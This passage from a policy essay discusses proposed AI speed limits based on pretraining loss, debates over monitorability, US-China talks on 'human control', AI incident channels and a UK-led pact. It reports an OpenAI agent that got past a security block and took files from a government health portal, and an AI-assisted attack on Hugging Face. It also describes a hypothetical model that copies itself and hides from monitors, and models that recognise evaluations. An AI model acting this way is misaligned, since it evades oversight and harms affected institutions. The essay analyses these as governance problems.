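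The parties would first need to agree on a common text for measuring each model's loss. A model that has trained on a lot of similar code will predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily being more capable at anything else. Patel and Han (2026) had this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* when they compared training methods from different years. Their models had learned from different data, so they gave up on comparing losses on a fixed text and tested what the models could do instead. A broad collection of texts would be fairer than one company's code, but the parties would still have to decide how much of it should be code, science or Chinese.

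They would also have to allow for different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens, with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the text equally well, but their perplexities are 2.2 and 2.7. Dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte, where a bit is the loss on a fair coin toss.

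Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte as the measure of capability when he backed OpenAI's initiative. OpenAI had let Microsoft run its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, and the two companies use the same tokeniser. Microsoft's model scored 0.819, which Suleyman called roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two rivals can therefore get comparable numbers if they cooperate.

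Cheating would be harder to prevent. Companies normally want a low loss, but a company close to the limit would want a higher one, which is much easier to get. It could format the test awkwardly or move some useful data from pretraining into a later stage. An outside evaluator could keep the test text secret, run the test itself and examine the whole training process. It could then tell rivals only whether the model was within the limit. This would also reduce the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in letting competitors know exactly who is ahead, a risk Pachocki accepted when he published OpenAI's numbers.

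The proposal's largest weakness is that a model's score doesn't establish how dangerous it is. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but Microsoft's similar score doesn't show that a system built on MAI-2 could or would do the same. That depends on the system's later training, its tools and how closely people watch it. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers note that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate either. Perplexity also doesn't compare AI with people, although OpenAI's first principle is about the gap between them. A loss of 0.70 can't be read like an IQ score, which places someone relative to other people, because there is no human average to compare it with.

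Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either. It can't reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects small improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.60, but less than a quarter if it were 0.40. Negotiators would be choosing a limit without knowing where the danger lay, much like Barrett and Dannenberg's students.

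### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that a limit on loss alone would not work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but explains that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

Anthropic tracks those gains with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines many tests into one score by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so models don't all have to take the same tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

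| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase points, as the boat in *Coast Runners* did. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with larger pretrained bases also showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku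 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit that kept companies on weaker base models and heavier reinforcement learning might therefore make their AI less safe. Kaplan cautions that this evidence is less clear than it looks, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another problem in Anthropic's reply. Companies waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train models, and they might jump well past the limit when it rose.

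Counting training operations has a different weakness. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added on X that these included models that had advanced the frontier. A regulator that looked only at models above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would have missed most of these Claude models. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit a hundred times lower, but better algorithms would weaken that limit too. Loss is a better measure in this respect, because a more efficient pretraining method lowers the loss for the same number of operations. Developers can also forecast the loss before a training run and check it during the run, whereas they can't reliably predict a model's specific abilities.

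Kaplan would combine several measures. Ability tests cover reinforcement learning, but developers can run them only once a model exists and must keep replacing tests that have become too easy. Direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring come closest to von Wendt's definition of uncontrollable AI, provided the model doesn't deliberately underperform. Kaplan would also track how much AI speeds up AI research. This measure bears most directly on recursive self-improvement, but it requires a guess about how fast the research would have gone without AI. METR has tried to estimate this for Anthropic. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as before, and that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

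The last two items on Kaplan's list are embedded evaluators and a waiting period before new models help build their successors. Neither is a measurement, but both could help if the measurements missed something.

### Why monitorability comes first

Monitorability is how well people or other software can tell what a model is doing and why. Altman and Brockman want it to be the main condition for passing the first threshold, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, describes three tasks that depend on it: checking a model before release, watching it in use, and investigating if something goes wrong. A developer that can't do these tasks can't tell whether its other safeguards work. This is why OpenAI's off switch didn't help in the July attack.

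AI may become even harder to oversee as it advances. A UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor and colleagues, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, describes ways this could happen. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to work even less well at the next level of loss. According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts that better pretrained models can do more reasoning without necessarily writing it down.

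This link between pretraining and oversight is probably the best argument for using perplexity. As o3 and GPT-4.5 show, perplexity is a poor predictor of what a finished model can do, but it may better predict how much of the model's thinking its supervisors can read. If so, a company could treat low perplexity as a warning that its current monitors might stop working, even if it didn't know which new abilities the model would have.

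Kaplan still thinks monitoring models can help catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with a test, if they become more capable along with the models they watch. Pachocki's example of the milestone he has in mind is a replacement for monitors that read models' written reasoning.

Neither has specified how good a monitor would have to be. Suppose it had to catch 99% of forbidden actions. If a company's agents carried out ten million tasks a day and one task in 100,000 included such an action, the monitor would miss about one a day. That might be tolerable if the agent had deleted a test file, but not if it had copied its own weights to an outside computer.

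The standard would also be hard to test, because a model might behave well only during the test. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of ability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A good result may therefore show that a monitor works, or only that the model did not misbehave while it was being tested.

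### Who would interpret the limit?

Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", but they don't say who would exercise it. Suppose the first limit is a loss of 0.70, and a company's new base model scores 0.71, just within the limit. After reinforcement learning, it outperforms every earlier model on ability tests. The company could cite the loss to justify continuing, while a rival could cite the ability tests and demand that it stop. Both would have a case, because OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which is calculated from loss, alongside other evaluations. Relying on loss alone would avoid this dispute, but it would allow another model like o3, whose reinforcement learning added abilities that the base model's loss didn't measure.

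OpenAI says shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and complains that when it paused work in September, it didn't know whether its rivals were following comparable rules. In the worked game, a developer that feared disaster needed this kind of information before it could justify holding back. But rivals would learn little from OpenAI's compliance if OpenAI could decide for itself what counted as complying.

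Support for publishing the numbers is wider than support for the limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, but Kaplan rejects a limit based on loss alone. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept a limit. Even if they did, someone with enough computing power could continue pretraining a downloaded model until its loss fell below the limit, and the original developer could not stop them.

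## Human control in talks between governments

Governments could interpret and enforce a limit like OpenAI's, but so far they have mostly just agreed on the phrase "human control". Since 2024, American, Chinese and British leaders have all called for human control of AI, or of some use of it.

In talks between governments, "human control" can refer to at least three promises: that a person will approve each military action, that people will be able to stop any AI system already in use, or that nobody in the country will build a system people could not stop. Only the last promise would rule out uncontrollable AI. For example, an army could have an officer approve every strike while a company in the same country built an AI that nobody could switch off.

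### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's account has almost the same sentence (Pekingnology, *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

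Both governments put the sentence in a paragraph about AI, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI could still detect a missile, estimate where it would land and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. Neither account describes a way for each side to check what the other does. The promise was easy to make because neither leader had an obvious reason to let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war.

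The American and Chinese accounts differ on military uses of AI other than nuclear weapons. Only the American one reports that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". Two years later, Chinese state television described the Lima meeting as covering military AI as well, in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

### Washington: a dialogue with two names

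By then American and Chinese officials had held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

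Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks again, and announced the details after meeting in Washington that September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

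Neither passage mentions human control. Xi had used the phrase at the White House on 24 September, when he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control" (DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*). A social media account run by China's state broadcaster then said that his call to manage AI well referred to misuse and loss of control, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. That explanation covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it is a commentator's interpretation of a speech.

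The new name makes a definition harder to write. Trump dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, and the White House announced after the summit that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. Mint reports that China's foreign ministry did not confirm this, but said that it respected the American wording and that all parties could "seek consensus". On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to use the new term for all AI. Official American usage now applies it to both customer-service chatbots and the kind of system that MIRI's draft treaty would ban, so negotiators who wanted to ban only the latter would need another term.

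### Shenzhen: an understanding nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

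The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, 2026). According to Voice of America (VOA), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Bessent's account would be open to interpretation even if both leaders confirmed it. A rule that people must take part in every military decision would prohibit a drone from firing on a small boat by itself, but a rule that covers only major actions might allow it, depending on what counts as major.

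Human involvement may also provide little protection against a machine's mistakes. CCTV News retells a CNN report that American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. An officer checked the report just in time and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

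| Official words | A person approves military actions | People can stop a system in use | Nobody builds a system people could not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024, both governments | Yes, for using nuclear weapons | No | No |
| Washington, 2026, both governments | No | No, though a warning might help | No |
| Xi's remarks in Washington and Shenzhen | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps, but nobody has a duty to do anything |
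| Bessent's account of Shenzhen | Yes, at least for major actions | No | No |
| Trump's "joint guardrails" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The only promise that both governments have put in writing concerns nuclear weapons. Xi's wording, that AI should always remain under human control, is the broadest. Taken literally, it would rule out building any AI that people could not always stop. But Xi did not name any forbidden system or explain what his remarks would mean for Alibaba's plan to reach superintelligence.

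Chinese officials may also have political control in mind. China's spy chief has warned that AI could threaten political and ideological stability, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. Officials in Beijing might consider a chatbot that criticised the Communist Party out of control, even if people could still turn it off.

### How an incident channel would work

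People often compare the new AI channel to the hotline between Moscow and Washington. American and Soviet diplomats agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It was an encrypted telegraph link that let leaders explain what their own forces were doing. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood the AI channel was already running.

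A government using the AI channel might have to explain what a private company's software was doing, and might not know. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security measure blocked it. The agent found a way into a government health data portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI didn't notice until a review in August, and told Australia by email on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, the American government couldn't have warned anyone until OpenAI reported the incident.

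Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, therefore says in a VOA article on the channel that each government would first need to make its big AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them, and each would probably need technical staff to handle the messages.

Some incidents would go unreported even with reporting rules. Several of the best Chinese models are free to download, so an agent that attacked an American hospital might run on a Chinese model without the model's developer knowing. Bessent thinks China came to the talks partly because it hadn't realised how powerful these models were.

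The threshold is harder to agree on. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Bessent proposed covering incidents that could affect national security, according to AP's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The table applies these three thresholds to one imaginary event and to some real events, treating each real event as if it had affected both countries.

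| Event | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent enters a government health data portal | Report | Probably no report | Probably report |
| A swarm of agents breaks into Hugging Face | Report | Probably no report | Arguable |
| A chatbot's mistake nearly leads troops to board a ship | No report | No report, since an officer caught it | Report |
| A model copies itself around its developer's data centre and hides from monitors for a week | No report | No report | Only if someone judges it a threat |

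The imaginary model is the closest to von Wendt's uncontrollable AI, but it is the least likely to trigger a message. To cover it, the governments would have to agree that it is serious when a model hides from monitors or copies itself without permission, even if nobody gets hurt. That agreement would define only part of what they mean by losing control, because a duty to report such behaviour does not forbid anyone from building a system capable of it.

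A very low threshold would produce so many reports that the useful warnings would be hard to find. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs in November that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*). Most such attacks presumably have a person behind them, so the governments would also have to separate crimes committed with AI from accidents caused by it.

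One of the channel's main purposes is to help governments tell accidents from attacks. A Chinese scholar quoted by AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. But a government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to blame it on an AI malfunction.

Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to report 90% of accidents and to pass off 30% of attacks as accidents. If Washington reports an accident, their estimate of the chance that it was one should rise to 75%. If Washington stays silent, it should fall to 12.5%. Once the governments have a channel for these reports, a company that takes months to disclose an accident can therefore make its own government look guilty by keeping it silent.

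Governments will also hesitate to reveal secrets. If the United States reported that an unreleased model had broken into a network through an unknown flaw, China would learn about both the model and the flaw. A message could give the time of the incident, the affected systems and how to block the agent, but leave out how the model works. Triolo thinks the channel could survive tension, but only if the two sides protect sensitive information.

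American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends learning from those talks. It finds that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit. An annual discussion of what counted as an incident might gradually produce the shared vocabulary that the summit texts lack.

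### What each side thinks the other wants

Trump's language about AI changed between September and November 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. Later that month he told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" (LBC, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful".

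In the same speech he again opposed regulation, but reports differ on which kind. VOA quotes him as opposing "globalist" regulation, while Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026) has "robust". An American president could still sign a strict agreement with China if he objected only to globalist rules, but not if he objected to robust ones.

Trump has given no sign of wanting to slow down, and he treats America's lead over China as a reason to keep going. After the Washington summit he said that America was leading China by a lot and would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the lead at a year or more and said, "I'm not looking to open it up." A country that really was a year ahead could pause for six months and still be in front, unless the pause helped the other side catch up faster.

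Warnings in China's official press have also become stronger. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

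An essay in a party journal makes it safer for Chinese officials to raise the danger, though it does not bind the government. It also gives Americans public evidence, of the kind von Wendt's plan requires, that some of their rivals share the fear.

After the Washington summit, Li Yan, who directs a technology and cybersecurity institute at a Chinese state think tank, wrote in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that the AI race was a typical prisoner's dilemma. Li argued that everyone moves faster as calls to slow down grow louder, because nobody will stop alone. Li suggested that the two countries notify each other of incidents and set red lines for high-risk behaviour, and quoted China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, as wanting to fit the brakes before driving off.

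Chinese commentators were much less friendly when the call to slow down came from American companies. Alberto quotes the Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on standards among themselves. Amodei could reply that companies can't wait for a treaty and that nobody should rely on promises they can't check.

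American policy gives China further reason for suspicion. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chinese officials find it hard to tell a request for joint restraint from an effort to keep China behind. Americans can likewise suspect that Xi calls for human control because China is behind and wants to slow the United States.

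Each side has an unflattering explanation for why the other wanted to talk. Bessent attributes China's willingness to its alarm at its own models. Chinese commentators thought Washington feared that China was gaining an advantage, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). If both governments believe these explanations, they will discount each other's warnings about AI. They could then both fear the technology and still keep racing, like the distrustful developers in the worked game.

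Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He told a panel that America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The scholar in AI Safety in China also considers a sweeping framework unrealistic. She recommends narrower work, including joint exercises and talks about terminology.

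### Burnham's proposed pact

Other governments have tried to go further without the two leaders. In September 2026 more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, backed a Finland-led declaration that AI should stay under human control and that frontier models should have to be tested before release. The United States, China and Britain did not sign (Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). Darren Jones, a former British cabinet minister, urged Burnham to join and then broker an agreement with Washington. Burnham preferred to present Britain as an "honest broker" with its own plan.

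He set out that plan on 30 November, the day Amodei and OpenAI published their latest proposals. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives its core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to adopt it in a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
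- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is the clearest official promise so far that people will be able to stop a system in use. It also calls for alignment and monitorability, each of which can fail on its own. None of the four guardrails forbids building a system that people could not stop, though the core principle seems to require such a ban. Burnham describes AI that improves itself without human direction as a "dangerous tipping point", but the guardrails set no limit on how close a company may come to it.

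Burnham based his warning on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute thinks AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee them, though it is "highly uncertain". It wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and "there is no reliable evidence they will ..." (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). If the institute is right, a developer that accepted the principle today could not yet show that its next few models would comply.

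VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call the same day and said he looked forward to working with governments to "get this balance right". The broadcaster Andrew Marr admires Burnham's ambition but doubts his power. In *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, Marr argues that control can't come from one country, and "certainly not this one". He thinks Trump isn't interested, and that the pact would need China even if America signed up. He expects that if Western politicians ordered their companies to halt, AI would leap ahead in China instead.

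Marr's objection to a Western halt is strong, but Burnham proposed transparency and outside checks, which give rivals much less to exploit than a halt would. Britain can also offer other countries the institute's experience of testing models. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The standards might include a way to tell whether people have kept control.

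The schedule is slow for such an urgent warning. The Manchester summit is set for 27–28 November 2027, and Burnham admits that the world can't wait for it. By Amodei's September forecast, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet more than two months before the leaders meet.
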